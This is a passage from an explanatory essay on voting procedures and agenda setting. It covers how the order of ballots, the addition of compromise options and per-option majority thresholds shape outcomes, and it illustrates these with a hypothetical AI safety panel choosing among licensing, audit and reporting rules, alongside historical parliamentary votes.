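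They prove that a fixed list works for the amendment procedure only if the last option is directly connected to all the others. Suppose the body considers compulsory insurance as well as the three original rules, and everyone whose favourite isn't the audit ranks the audit second. The audit is then at the centre of the diagram, so the body can take the other three rules in any order as long as it leaves the audit until last.

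### Strategic votes in parliaments

A Swiss pension reform shows what can happen when the first vote isn't between the two extreme options. The chamber that represents the cantons had to choose among a radical reform that treated spouses as individuals, a moderate reform, and the existing system, in which a married woman's benefits depended mainly on her husband's contributions. The radical reform beat the moderate one by 24 votes to 19, but then lost to the existing system by 30 to 13.

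If preferences were single-peaked and members voted sincerely, the radical reform should have received at least 24 votes on the second ballot, because everyone who preferred it to the moderate reform also preferred it to the existing system. Instead, at least eleven members seem to have voted for it on the first ballot and against it on the second, presumably because they wanted the existing system to face a weak opponent. Kleiner and Moldovanu cite a study by Senti, who concluded that the moderate reform was the Condorcet winner.

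The radical reform had the same effect as a killer amendment, a change that makes a bill fail when it would otherwise have passed. Members of a safety panel who wanted to keep a reporting rule could try to defeat the audit in the same way. They would propose a ban on new models, help the ban beat the audit and then vote for reporting over the ban.

Voting on the extremes first would prevent this, because voters would choose between the ban and reporting before comparing either with the audit. More generally, with single-peaked preferences and simple majority voting, adding an option cannot make the Condorcet winner lose unless the new option is the Condorcet winner of the longer list.

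*The failure of a Nazi "killer" amendment* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2020) describes how the Nazi party, with support from its Communist enemies, tried to sink a 1928 motion in the German parliament to tolerate the new government. The plan would have worked if the parliament's president had not used the agenda to counter it. The order of votes can thus defeat a killer amendment as well as help one, which is a good reason not to leave it to one person's discretion on the day.

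Germany's modern parliament usually votes on the extremes first. In 2008, it had four options for research on embryonic stem cells: ban it, keep the existing limit of 40 cell lines, allow about 500, or remove the limit. Members voted first on removing the limit and then on the ban, and rejected both. They then chose 500 lines over 40 by 346 votes to 228.

Of the 546 members who voted in all three ballots, 539 cast votes consistent with sincere voting under single-peaked preferences. This is strong evidence that the preferences were close to single-peaked, but weaker evidence about whether members were thinking strategically, because strategic and sincere members would vote the same way on a convex agenda.

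A body can also create a hole by splitting a decision between two groups. The Swedish parliament, which then had two chambers, once had to decide whether to give a riflemen's association 500,000 crowns, 470,000 or nothing. Each chamber first voted between 500,000 and nothing. If the chambers reached different final decisions, a joint vote would choose between those two decisions.

In one chamber, the Social Democrats' favourite option, giving nothing, lost the first ballot. Thirty-six of their 39 members then abstained from the second, in which a grant of 500,000 beat one of 470,000 by 37 votes to 32. The Social Democrats liked the larger grant least, but they may have hoped it would be easier to defeat in the joint vote. The other chamber chose to give nothing, and the grant of 500,000 won the joint vote by 197 to 168. Members of an AI safety panel could gamble in a similar way if the panel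 gave the same question to a technical committee and a policy committee, then voted between their answers.

### How much power each procedure gives the chair

Voting on the extremes first offers no such guarantee when preferences form a cycle. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) compares what a chair can achieve under the two procedures when members know one another's rankings and look ahead. It covers every required majority from one vote to unanimity.

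If one option gets the required number of votes against every rival, and no rival gets that many against it, the chair has no power over the result under either procedure. Otherwise, the chair can get any result under the successive procedure that is possible under the amendment procedure, and sometimes others.

Under the successive procedure, an option placed first has to beat only the result that would follow if members rejected it. Under the amendment procedure, it must also beat the results of all the shorter agendas that start further down the list.

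One of Barberà and Gerber's examples shows how much the order of the votes can matter. Suppose the members in the cycle above have a fourth option, self-assessment, in which developers examine their own models. All three members rank it immediately below the independent audit. Under the successive procedure, the chair sets the order self-assessment, licence, reporting, audit.

Working backwards from the last ballot, we find that reporting would beat the audit and the licence would beat reporting, so rejecting self-assessment would lead to the licence. Members 1 and 3 prefer self-assessment to the licence, so they adopt it on the first ballot, although everyone would rather have the audit. Barberà and Gerber prove that under the amendment procedure a body can never adopt one option when all its members prefer another, whatever majority it requires.

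Under simple majority, the chair is unable to change the outcome by choosing the order in the widest range of cases. In the running example, the licence wins in any order if two votes are enough. The order can matter if an option instead needs all three votes to defeat one that comes later on the agenda. Neither the licence nor the audit can get three votes against the other, so under the amendment procedure the chair can make either one win by putting it last.

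Under the amendment procedure, requiring unanimity gives the chair at least as many results to choose from as any other requirement. But raising the required majority does not always give the chair more power. In another of Barberà and Gerber's examples, with five members, the chair can get any of three options when three votes are enough, but only two of them when four are needed.

Bredereck and colleagues measured the chair's power over sincere voters with 135 sets of real rankings from a public data library. For each set, they counted the options other than the original winner that could win under some order. The table gives the average share of such options.

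| Number of options | Sets of rankings | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four | 108 | 15.7% | 0% |
| Seven or more | 27 | 8.1% | 3.5% |

With an odd number of sincere voters, the chair can always change the result of the amendment procedure when there is no Condorcet winner, so the zero means that all 108 of the smaller sets had one. Cycles may therefore be rare in practice. The chair still had some power under the successive procedure, because sincere voters can reject a Condorcet winner that is voted on early.

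Both comparisons favour the amendment procedure. The difference matters less when a body's members have single-peaked preferences and vote on the extremes first, because the Condorcet winner then wins under either procedure.

### Why computational difficulty is weak protection

Finding an order that makes a chosen option win is computationally easy. For sincere voters under both procedures, Bredereck and colleagues give algorithms that remain practical even with many options.

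Yang studied how a chair could manipulate the result by adding or removing options or voters while keeping the order fixed. Working out which options to add or remove is easy under the amendment procedure but hard in general under the successive procedure, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as the numbers grow. Working out which voters to remove can be hard under both procedures. Yang takes such results as a sign of how well a procedure resists manipulation, but acknowledges that people can often solve hard election problems efficiently in practice.

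The difficulty of computing a successful manipulation gives a small committee almost no protection. Three options can be ordered in six ways, and seven in 5,040. If the chair can remove any of nine rival drafts, 512 lists are possible, and an eleven-member panel has 2,048 possible combinations of attendees. An ordinary laptop can check all of these almost instantly.

The chair's main difficulty is finding out what the members want. Bredereck and colleagues found that when some rankings are incomplete, it is hard under both procedures to tell whether an option can still win. On a small panel, however, the chair may be able to learn most of the missing preferences through a few private conversations.

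### Rules to adopt in advance

Since information is the main obstacle, the body should fix the order before anyone knows the members' preferences. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) supports this with a model of a different kind of ballot. In the model, voters see options one at a time and may approve as many as they like, but they approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have already seen.

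In one example, two of five voters prefer option *a* to option *b* and three prefer *b*, but all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, *b* wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees *a* first, *a* wins by five to three. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that, under a broad class of voting rules, a planner who knows nothing about the voters cannot manipulate the order without risking a worse result. However, even limited information can make safe manipulation possible. The model doesn't cover a sequence of majority votes, but a chair who sets the agenda for one has a similar advantage.

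Even if the rule is to vote on extreme options first, members may disagree about which options are extreme. Kleiner and Moldovanu accept that people could exploit this, and that a rigid procedural rule would prevent it. The Bundesrat, Germany's second chamber, votes first on the proposal that departs most from the status quo. An AI safety panel could agree on a similar test before it receives any drafts, for example by ranking proposals by how much a developer must do before releasing a model. If members cannot agree on a single scale, their preferences may not be single-peaked, and the guarantee that sincere voting is safe may not apply.

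The body should also say who may add options, and until when. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* explains that many legislatures accept a new proposal only if it is "in order", and some also require it to be "germane" to one already under discussion. These rules may keep out irrelevant amendments, but a ban on new models would be germane to a debate about licences. The body should therefore place a late option on the agenda according to its content. If the body instead put it to a vote against the draft it amends, its sponsors could choose which option it had to beat.

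Finally, the body should publish the whole voting tree. With four or more options under the amendment procedure, a list cannot show which pairing follows each result, and a chair who fills in the gaps during the meeting regains control of the agenda. The body should mark each branch of the tree with the majority needed and the option that survives if neither reaches it, because that default can decide the result under a unanimity rule.

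## Adding a compromise option

A late proposal can defeat a reform, but it can also offer two opposed camps a compromise that is everyone's second choice. Suppose a panel is split between the licence and reporting, the only options on its list. Adding the audit raises total welfare if both camps like it nearly as much as their own favourite.

Take one member from each camp, a safety researcher who wants the licence and a developer who wants reporting. Each gives their own favourite a utility of 1 and the other's favourite 0. The researcher values the audit at *t*₁ and the developer at *t*₂. Either of the original rules gives a total of 1, so the audit is the welfare-best option when

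*t*₁ + *t*₂ > 1.

If the values are 0.9 and 0.6, the audit's total is 1.5, and both members should want it on the list before they know who will win. If the values are 0.3 and 0.4, both members dislike the audit and its total is only 0.7, so they would do better to toss a coin between the licence and reporting.

When the camps differ in size, the larger camp's valuation of the audit has more weight in the total. With seven researchers and four developers, the licence gives a total of 7, so the audit is better only if 7*t*₁ + 4*t*₂ is greater than 7. If the researchers value the audit at 0.9, it is better as long as the developers value it at 0.2 or more. If the researchers value it at 0.4, the licence is better even if the developers value the audit at 1. In both cases, the licence wins a majority vote against the audit by seven to four.

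### Finding out whether the compromise is worth having

Börgers and Postl (2009) study this pair of members in *Efficient compromising*. Both know that their rankings are opposed, but neither knows how much the other values the compromise. The two values are drawn independently from the same known distribution. Börgers and Postl prove that no rule can both get honest reports and adopt the compromise exactly when the two values add up to more than 1.

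Each member is tempted to understate how much they value the compromise to get their favourite, or to overstate it if doing so has no downside. A rule can keep members honest only if they must accept a smaller chance of their favourite to get a better chance of the compromise.

Börgers and Postl show that no rule can be both honest and efficient. One way to prevent lying would be to give the licence a chance of 1 − *t*₂ and reporting a chance of 1 − *t*₁ whenever the values add up to less than 1 and the compromise fails. The researcher would get *t*₁ with the compromise and 1 − *t*₂ without it, and so would want the compromise exactly when *t*₁ + *t*₂ is greater than 1. The same holds for the developer, so neither could gain by lying. But if the values are 0.3 and 0.4, the licence needs a 60% chance and reporting a 70% chance, which is impossible because they add up to 130%. Any other honest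 and efficient rule would need the same chances on average.

They then computed the best rule that does give members an incentive to report honestly, allowing each member 80 evenly spaced values. When all values are equally likely, this rule makes the efficient choice except when one member considers the compromise almost worthless (below about 0.08). In that case it practically never adopts the compromise, even if the other member values it at 0.99. This lowers total welfare by about 0.015%. Across 100 different distributions of values, the loss was always below 0.025%.

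The loss is larger, up to about 5%, when one member's welfare counts for more than the other's. An efficient rule would then never adopt the favourite of the member with less weight. That member would have nothing to give up in return for the compromise, and so no reason to be honest about how much they value it.

These results are more encouraging than those for a yes-or-no decision, where asking about intensity adds nothing if members are alike in advance. With all values equally likely, always adopting the compromise or always adopting one of the extremes gives an average total of 1, while the efficient choice gives 1.167. The best rule under which members report honestly achieves nearly all of that gain.

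However, a real panel would struggle to use this rule. Whenever the compromise fails, the rule draws lots between the two extremes, with odds that depend on the distribution of values. The odds that Börgers and Postl computed followed no particular pattern. The rule also requires everyone to know how the members rank the options.

In a cruder procedure, the two members vote on the audit, which passes only if both vote yes. If it fails, they toss a fair coin between the licence and reporting. Each member does best to vote yes if they value the audit at more than 0.5, whatever the other does. If all values are equally likely, both vote yes a quarter of the time, and their total value then averages 1.5. The overall average is 1.125, which achieves three quarters of the possible gain. A final ballot would have the same effect as the coin if both camps thought they had an even chance of winning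 it.

### When members learn from one another's votes

All of this assumes that members know what they want. With AI risk, the rule a member prefers may depend on what other members know. A developer whose model behaved well in testing might want a licensing rule after learning that four competitors' models behaved badly.

Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023), in *Voting with interdependent values*, model such a group. In terms of the three rules, put reporting at −1 on a scale of strictness, the audit at 0 and the licence at 1. Each member has private evidence, which is either reassuring (−1) or alarming (1). A member's ideal strictness is

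γ × own evidence + (1 − γ) × average of the others' evidence,

where γ is the weight the member gives to their own evidence. Members prefer whichever rule is closest to their ideal. If γ is 1, they ignore one another's evidence, as in the earlier examples.

Suppose there are five members and γ is 0.4. If three have alarming evidence, each of them has two alarmed and two reassured colleagues, whose evidence averages 0. The ideal for each alarmed member is therefore 0.4, which is closer to the audit than to the licence.

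| Members with alarming evidence | Ideal strictness of the majority | Full-information Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Licence |
| 4 | 0.7 | Licence |
| 3 | 0.4 | Audit |
| 2 | −0.4 | Audit |
| 1 | −0.7 | Reporting |
| 0 | −1 | Reporting |

The last column gives the rule that would beat each of the others if the members had shared all their evidence. When the evidence is split three to two, all five would choose the audit. If γ were 1, the audit would never win, because every member would want one of the extremes.

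Under the amendment procedure, the body should vote first between the licence and reporting and announce the count. Members vote according to their own evidence, so everyone can infer from a three-to-two result that the evidence is nearly balanced. All five then choose the audit over the licence in the second ballot. If the first result is four to one, the four alarmed members learn that their ideal is 0.7, so they stay with the licence and it wins.

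Nobody gains by misleading the others on the first ballot. Suppose three members are alarmed and one of the two reassured members votes for the licence anyway. The count is then four to one, so the alarmed members conclude that the danger is greater than it is and adopt the licence. This outcome is worse for the member who misled them, who wanted something slightly looser than the audit.

The successive procedure can fail even when it starts with an extreme option. Suppose the licence comes first and needs three votes. If at least three of the five members would vote yes after seeing alarming evidence, the licence passes when only three such members are alarmed, although everyone would have preferred the audit. If fewer than three would vote yes, the licence fails even when all five are alarmed. The members must vote before they know how many of them are alarmed, and once the licence passes,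 there is no second ballot to correct the mistake.

The amendment procedure runs into the same problem if the audit is on the first ballot. It can also fail if the chair announces only the winner, because the alarmed members cannot tell whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0. Neither the choice of procedure nor the publication of counts affects the result when members know their own preferences and the extreme options come first, but both matter once members have something to learn from one another.

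A body that must use the successive procedure can hold a preliminary vote on which extreme option to consider first, or let members talk before they vote. Gershkov and colleagues point out that either step can reveal the evidence members need. A straw poll could too, and unlike the poll in the running example, it would provide facts about the options themselves.

The favorable result for the amendment procedure depends on evidence being either alarming or reassuring. If evidence comes in degrees, members can exaggerate it. They have a reason to, because each gives their own evidence more weight than their colleagues give it, and exaggerating can bring the others closer to their own view. Gershkov and colleagues prove that no procedure can then always find the full-information Condorcet winner, even if honesty only has to be each member's best strategy on average. The exceptions are groups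 whose members ignore one another's evidence or give everyone's evidence the same weight.

Safety test results are usually a matter of degree, so a panel would do better to have an independent evaluator show members the results before they vote than to infer them from the ballots.

### Which extreme to vote on first

In an earlier paper, *The Art of Compromising*, the same four economists (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2019) conclude that if the successive procedure starts with an extreme, it should usually be the one with less expected support.

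Imagine a body of 101 members, about 35 of whom are likely to have reassuring evidence. Alarmed members give their own evidence a weight of 0.2, while reassured members give theirs a weight of 0.7. The alarmed members prefer the audit to the licence if at least 32 members are reassured. Suppose only 25 turn out to be reassured.

If reporting is voted on first, those 25 vote for it. The other 76 see how few opponents they have, reject the audit and get the licence, which is the full-information Condorcet winner. If the licence is voted on first, the alarmed members still expect about 35 opponents, so they give up on it and then adopt the audit without learning how few opponents they have.

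This fits the common practice of leaving the government's proposal until last, since it is usually expected to have the most support. But the order that finds the Condorcet winner isn't always better for total welfare. Suppose utility falls by one unit for each unit of distance from a member's ideal. In the body of 101, if the licence is chosen over the audit, each of the 76 alarmed members gains 0.2 and each of the 25 others loses 1. The total loss of 25 exceeds the total gain of 15.2, so the hasty compromise was the better result.

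The amendment procedure would also have adopted the licence. Gershkov and colleagues find that the amendment procedure produces at least as much welfare as the successive procedure in most cases. The exceptions are cases like the one just described, in which everyone rejects the first extreme and the body adopts the compromise without learning how the evidence is split. Either procedure may then produce more welfare, and the successive procedure does so when the majority is nearly indifferent.

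### Where to place the compromise

Whoever drafts the middle option also decides how strict it is. Under the amendment procedure, this option can win only if the majority, after seeing the first count, finds it closer to their ideal than the extreme option on their own side. In the group of five, four alarmed members have an ideal of 0.7, so they would reject an audit at 0 but accept a tougher one at 0.5. An option halfway between the camps can therefore be too far from the larger camp's ideal to win.

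Gershkov and colleagues suggest that Theresa May made this kind of mistake when she tried to get a Brexit deal through the British parliament. She tried to satisfy the members of her own party who wanted a hard Brexit, although they were a minority, when a softer deal might have won over much of the opposition.

In a large body, a drafter who wants what is best for the whole group should place the compromise at the group's best point if it can win there, and otherwise at the nearest point where it can. Suppose 35% of members are reassured and everyone gives their own evidence a weight of 0.4. The alarmed majority then has an ideal of 0.58 and will prefer a compromise to the licence only if it is stricter than 0.16. If the group's best point were 0, the drafter should propose an audit slightly stricter than 0.16.

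A camp that wants only its own extreme would propose a compromise for a different reason, to insure itself against losing. With the same weights, a large camp that favours the licence would place the compromise at about −0.2, closer to reporting. Its members would never choose such a weak audit if they turned out to be the majority, but if the reassured members had a narrow majority instead, they would prefer the audit to reporting. A side may therefore offer what looks like a generous concession to protect itself.

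Two camps can also draft a compromise. In *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026), one side offers a set of policies. The other side either picks one of them or rejects the set and offers its own, which must be at least as large. The first side must then choose from that second set.

Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, and researchers want it as high as possible while developers want it as low as possible. If the researchers offer the range from 60 to 100, the developers can accept and get 60. If they reject it and offer 0 to 40 instead, the researchers will choose 40. The researchers do best to offer 50 to 100, and the result is 50.

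The arbitrator doesn't need to know anyone's preferences, but the drawback is that the result doesn't depend on how strong those preferences are. Echenique and Núñez rate a policy for each side by the share of possible policies that side likes less, and look for the policy that gives the worse-off side the highest rating. Here that policy is a strictness of 50, even if it would ruin the developers and the researchers hardly care.

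### The flag of the Weimar Republic

A German vote in 1919 shows how a compromise can succeed after a first ballot reveals the other side's strength. The National Assembly was writing the new republic's constitution and had to choose a flag. The government proposed black, red and gold, the colours of the nineteenth-century democratic movement. Conservatives wanted to keep the black, white and red of the fallen empire, and the far left wanted plain red. Members of two centrist parties proposed a compromise, with black, red and gold as the national colours and a version of the imperial flag for ships.

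The Assembly used the successive procedure and voted on the furthest-reaching proposals first. It rejected red, as everyone expected. It then rejected the imperial colours by 190 votes to 111 and adopted the compromise by 211 to 90 (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023, *Voting on the Flag of the Weimar Republic*). The government's proposal was last on the agenda, so it never came to a vote.

The Social Democrats, the largest party in the government, decided the result. Of the 107 present, 106 voted against the imperial colours and then for the compromise. If those 106 had voted against the compromise, it would have lost by 196 to 105 and the government's flag would probably have won. Gershkov and colleagues (2019) suggest that the Social Democrats first wanted the government's flag and changed their minds when more than a third of the votes went to the imperial colours.

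The roll calls can't prove this, because members who had wanted the compromise from the start would have voted the same way. The party had also shown some flexibility months earlier by having the proposal changed to allow a separate flag for ships. The vote is therefore consistent with learning between ballots but is weak evidence that learning caused the result.

The conservatives fit the theory less well. Of the 50 members of the two conservative parties who took part, 49 voted against the compromise, although it was closer to the imperial flag than the only remaining alternative. Gershkov and colleagues suspect that these members expected it to pass anyway and wanted to show their voters that they would not give up their position.

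Much of the conservative public never accepted the flag, and the Nazis restored the imperial colours in 1933. A model that adds up utilities on the day of the vote doesn't account for whether the losers will keep fighting the decision.

### Letting a random group vote first

The first ballot can also go to a small part of the electorate. Hans Gersbach proposed this in *Assessment Voting* (2015). A random group of citizens votes on a proposal, and the authorities publish the result. The sponsors can then withdraw or revise the proposal. If they go ahead, everyone else votes or abstains, and the votes from both rounds count equally.

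The procedure aims to find the majority's choice without asking everyone to vote. *New Forms of Democracy* (Gersbach, 2022) describes a model with two options in which voting takes time. If the first group is large enough and its members are required or paid to vote, nobody chooses to vote in the second round. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada find that with a suitable first group, a large electorate will probably get the majority's choice at low or moderate cost.

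We can learn little from these results about members who care unequally, because everyone in the model in Gersbach's survey has equally intense preferences. Gersbach also hopes that members of the first group will study the question more carefully, since their votes are likely to settle it. He acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out this idea in a suitable model.

*Pendular Voting* (Britz and Gersbach, 2021) introduces a procedure that adds a compromise option to a vote between a proposal and the status quo. A random group votes on the proposal first. Depending on the result, the third option is either closer to the status quo than the proposal is or further from it. All citizens then compare the three options in pairs. For example, if reporting were the existing rule and the first group showed little support for the licence, the final ballot could include the audit as well as reporting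 and the licence.

*On Pendular Voting* (Gersbach, 2025) analyses the procedure for policies that lie on a line. The outcome can be closer to what the median voter wants than under standard procedures, even if the original proposer is selfish. This helps when a proposal is more extreme than most people want. It would not help C in the running example, where the median member's favourite is the licence and the audit is already on the list.

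### Strategic votes and the first group's legitimacy

Members of the first group have a reason to vote strategically. Someone who mildly supports the licence might vote against it to bring a more moderate option onto the ballot. In Gersbach's 2025 model, people may vote strategically in the first stage, but this doesn't change the final outcome. That result may not hold when policies differ in more than strictness.

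The final stage also needs a rule for cycles, because strategic voters can create them. Switzerland already lets voters compare an initiative, a counterproposal and the status quo in pairs. In *A Better Cycle-Breaker for Swiss Democracy?*, Gersbach, Casado Noguerales and Schenk write that if the results form a cycle, the option that beats the status quo wins. They argue that this rule invites strategic voting, and cite a 2010 initiative on deporting foreigners who commit crimes.

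Suppose 100 people choose among the licence (the initiative), the audit (the counterproposal) and reporting (the status quo). Forty rank them in that order. Another 25 put the audit first, then the licence, then reporting, and 35 put reporting first, then the audit, then the licence. If everyone votes sincerely, the audit beats the licence by 60 to 40 and reporting by 65 to 35.

The 40 supporters of the licence can change this result by voting for reporting over the audit. Reporting then beats the audit by 75 to 25, the audit beats the licence, and the licence beats reporting. Under the Swiss rule, the licence wins. Gersbach and colleagues propose that the middle option should win instead, so the licence's supporters would gain nothing by voting this way. Pendular voting includes this safeguard.

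Such a cycle may have occurred in a vote in Bern. Bochsler (2010) concluded that strategic voting had probably produced it, since the voters' sincere preferences seemed to lie along a single dimension.

The legitimacy of the first group is harder to secure. Its members have one vote each, like everyone else, but their published result can influence or even replace everyone else's vote. Gersbach accepts that the procedure depends on people feeling that the group represents them. An unlucky draw is also possible, and likely in a small body. If six of eleven panel members support a proposal and a random three vote first, there is a 42% chance that most of the three oppose it. A random first group therefore suits a national consultation on AI better than a stakeholder panel, which can let everyone take part in a non-binding first ballot.

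Pendular voting also leaves open who should write the third option. In Switzerland, parliament may draft a counterproposal to a popular initiative. If a panel gives the job to one of the camps, that camp can write a compromise that protects it in case its preferred option loses. A drafter from outside both camps would have less reason to do this, and the panel could limit the drafter's discretion by fixing in advance how far the new option moves for a given result in the first ballot.

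## Setting the majority that each option needs

In the running example, the licence wins because it needs only two votes. Requiring all three would protect C, but a body that demanded unanimity for every option would often end up with whichever option was last in the sequence. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov and colleagues instead give each option its own adoption threshold, and work out which thresholds maximise expected welfare when preferences are single-peaked and each member knows only their own preferences.

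Here the successive procedure takes the options in their natural order, for example from strictest to loosest. The first option needs the most votes, and no later option needs more than the one before it.

Using the same threshold for every option can produce a bad outcome. Suppose each of three members gains 0.1 from their favourite rule, gets nothing from their second choice and loses 1 from their last. Two members favour the licence, one favours reporting, and all three rank the audit second. If every option needs one or two votes, the licence wins and the total is −0.8. If every option needs three, both the licence and the audit fail, so reporting wins and the total is −1.9. But if the licence needs three votes and the audit needs one, the audit wins and the total is 0.

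### Why sincere voting is safe

When the options come up in their natural order, a sincere member votes no until their favourite is on the ballot, then yes to that option and any later ones. Gershkov and colleagues prove that no member can do better by voting differently, provided the other members also switch only once from no to yes.

A member whose favourite has not come up yet gains nothing by voting yes early. An early yes changes the result only if the option on the ballot is exactly one vote short. For example, it might need six votes and have five. Those five people will also vote yes on every later option, and no later option needs more than six votes. If the member waits, their yes will be enough to adopt their favourite, unless an option in between passes first. The member prefers either result to the option now on the ballot.

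Once a member's favourite option is on the ballot, a no vote can only lead to options further from it, so the member should vote yes.

The first half of the proof fails if thresholds rise, as they did in the earlier example where the licence needed two votes and the audit three.

Under the amendment procedure, Gershkov and colleagues note, sincere voting may not be safe if the required majority varies.

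### Moulin's phantom voters

These falling thresholds cover a broad class of voting rules. In 1980, Hervé Moulin described every rule for single-peaked preferences that is strategy-proof, treats members equally and adopts any option that everyone ranks first. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) gives the standard statement of his theorem, in which each such rule for *n* members adds *n* − 1 imaginary voters, called phantoms, with fixed favourites. The rule then chooses the median of the members' and phantoms' favourites.

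If there were *n* + 1 phantoms and they all favoured the licence, it would win even if every real member ranked it last. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), Moulin's theorem allows *n* + 1 phantoms only if we drop the condition that a rule never adopts an option when everyone prefers another.

Gershkov and colleagues prove that phantoms and falling thresholds describe the same set of rules. An option's threshold is the number of members, *n*, minus the number of phantoms that favour that option or an earlier one. Three members need two phantoms, which can be placed on three options in six ways.

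| Phantoms' favourites | Votes the licence needs | Votes the audit needs | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, licence | 1 | 1 | Licence |
| Licence, audit | 2 | 1 | Licence |
| Licence, reporting | 2 | 2 | Licence |
| Audit, audit | 3 | 1 | Audit |
| Audit, reporting | 3 | 2 | Audit |
| Reporting, reporting | 3 | 3 | Audit |

Simple majority rule places one phantom at each end, where they cancel each other out. If the phantoms favour the audit and reporting instead, the five favourites are licence, licence, audit, audit and reporting, and the middle one is the audit. The ballots give the same result, because the licence needs three votes and fails with two, and the audit then passes.

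A body could therefore skip the ballots, ask each member for their favourite option and calculate the median. Ballots may still be easier to defend in public than a calculation that includes imaginary voters.

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of voters and options. In 1991, the 658 members of the German parliament used the successive procedure to choose among four options for the seat of parliament and government. Gershkov and colleagues calculate that the members could have set the thresholds in 47,698,420 different ways.

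### Calculating the thresholds

To choose among these rules, Gershkov and colleagues compare each option with the one before it. Number the options in voting order, and let *G* be the average gain from option *k* over option *k* − 1 among people who prefer *k*. Let *L* be the average loss from the same change among people who prefer *k* − 1. Then

β(*k*) = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The threshold for option *k* − 1 is *n* × β(*k*), rounded up to a whole number. The last option needs only one vote. With two options, this matches the earlier formula for a single yes-or-no decision.

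The ratio is again the break-even point. If more than that share of members prefer option *k* − 1 to option *k*, the body should stop at *k* − 1.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each member's preferences are an independent draw from the same known distribution.
- People can be placed on a scale so that, for any two options, everyone below some point prefers the earlier one and everyone above it prefers the later one.
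- Every option is some possible member's favourite.
- β does not rise from one pair of options to the next.

If β rose, the formula could produce rising thresholds, and sincere voting would no longer be safe. A best set of falling thresholds would still exist, but the body would have to find it without the formula.

A late proposal changes only some of the thresholds. If someone adds a lighter audit between the original audit and reporting, the body has to set a threshold for the new option and recalculate the original audit's, but the licence's threshold stays the same.

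The phantom method also works when the options form a continuous scale. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) studies the case where members' favourites are equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale and each member's utility falls with the square of the distance between the outcome and their favourite. Evenly spaced phantoms then give the highest expected welfare of any strategy-proof rule.

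For example, if five members choose a level of strictness from 0 to 100, the phantom votes are at 20, 40, 60 and 80. If three members want 100 and two want 0, the median of all nine votes is 60, which is also the average of the five real votes. Simple majority rule would give 100.

### The thresholds for the three safety rules

Suppose A, B and C are typical of the people who might sit on the body. Then those who prefer the audit to the licence gain 1 on average from having the audit instead, and the others lose 0.1. The ratio is 1/1.1, or 0.91, as in the earlier vote on replacing the audit with the licence, so the licence again needs all three votes.

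Setting the audit's threshold requires an extra assumption, because none of the three members prefers reporting to the audit. Suppose a few possible members do, and would gain 0.5 on average if reporting replaced the audit. Those who prefer the audit would lose 0.63 on average (0.9 each for A and B, 0.1 for C). The ratio is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.63), or 0.44, which gives a threshold of two votes.

The guess of 0.5 doesn't need to be accurate, because any figure from about 0.32 to 1 gives the same threshold. A lower figure reduces it to one vote. Members who favour reporting would also lower the average gain of 1 in the first calculation, but the licence would still need all three votes as long as that average stayed above 0.2.

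The ballots are then simple:

1. A and B vote for the licence and C votes against. It has two votes and needs three, so it fails.
2. All three vote for the audit, because only reporting is left. It needs two votes, so it passes.

Everyone has voted sincerely, and total welfare is 2.8 instead of 2. A and B could not have saved the licence by voting differently, even if they had known C's preferences. The result is therefore more dependable than in Enelow's model, where the audit won only because A and B underestimated the licence.

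As in the two-option case, though, C's no vote blocks the licence only because whoever set the thresholds already knew that opponents of a licence usually lose much more than its supporters gain.

### What happens if the estimates are wrong

Suppose the body sets these thresholds, but A and B value the audit at 0.1 rather than 0.9. They would each lose 0.9 by giving up the licence, so the correct ratio is 1/1.9 and the licence should need only two votes. With a threshold of three, the body adopts the audit for a total of 1.2, when the licence would have given 2, so it loses 0.8. Conversely, if A and B value the audit at 0.9 but the body believes they value it at 0.1, it adopts the licence and also loses 0.8.

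A small body has plenty of room for error because the threshold must be a whole number. A larger body has less, as the table shows for the case where people who prefer the audit gain 1.

| Average loss to licence supporters if the audit replaces it | Ratio | Votes the licence needs, out of 3 | Votes the licence needs, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 3 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 2 | 14 |
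| 0.9 | 0.53 | 2 | 12 |

Even correct averages can give the wrong result for a particular group, because the method maximises expected welfare over all the groups that might have met. If C in that group would lose only 0.1 from the licence, the licence has a total of 2.9 and the audit 2.8, but the threshold still blocks the licence.

A body that knows nothing about its members' preferences has no good reason to raise the threshold above half. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that a voting rule should at least do no worse than a rule that always makes the opposite decision. If any distribution of preferences is possible, only weighted majority rules meet this standard.

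A unanimity rule could put every member on the losing side more often than not. Suppose a three-member body must agree unanimously to grant a licence, and in each vote one member, chosen at random, opposes it. The licence is always refused, so each member loses two thirds of the time. If the body always granted the licence instead, each would lose only one third of the time.

People are also not very good at choosing thresholds by instinct. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, asked 130 participants to choose thresholds for groups of five. Participants saw the possible gains and losses from a proposal and their probabilities, but did not yet know their own stake. For instance, if each member has a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5, the best threshold is four votes.

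On average, participants set higher thresholds when losses were large compared with gains. But they chose the best threshold less than half the time, and their choices would have captured only 63% of the available surplus even if everyone had voted sincerely. About 15% of votes were insincere, which lost a further 5% to 15%. A few participants who chose especially badly caused much of the loss. *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the paper, reports no significant bias towards simple majority or the status quo.

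Participants also mistakenly raised the threshold when a loss was more likely. The vote count already reflects the chance of losing, because that chance affects how many people vote no. Only the average size of the gains and losses should affect the threshold. A safety panel would therefore do better to estimate those averages and use the formula than to debate what majority feels right.

### Large groups and changing circumstances

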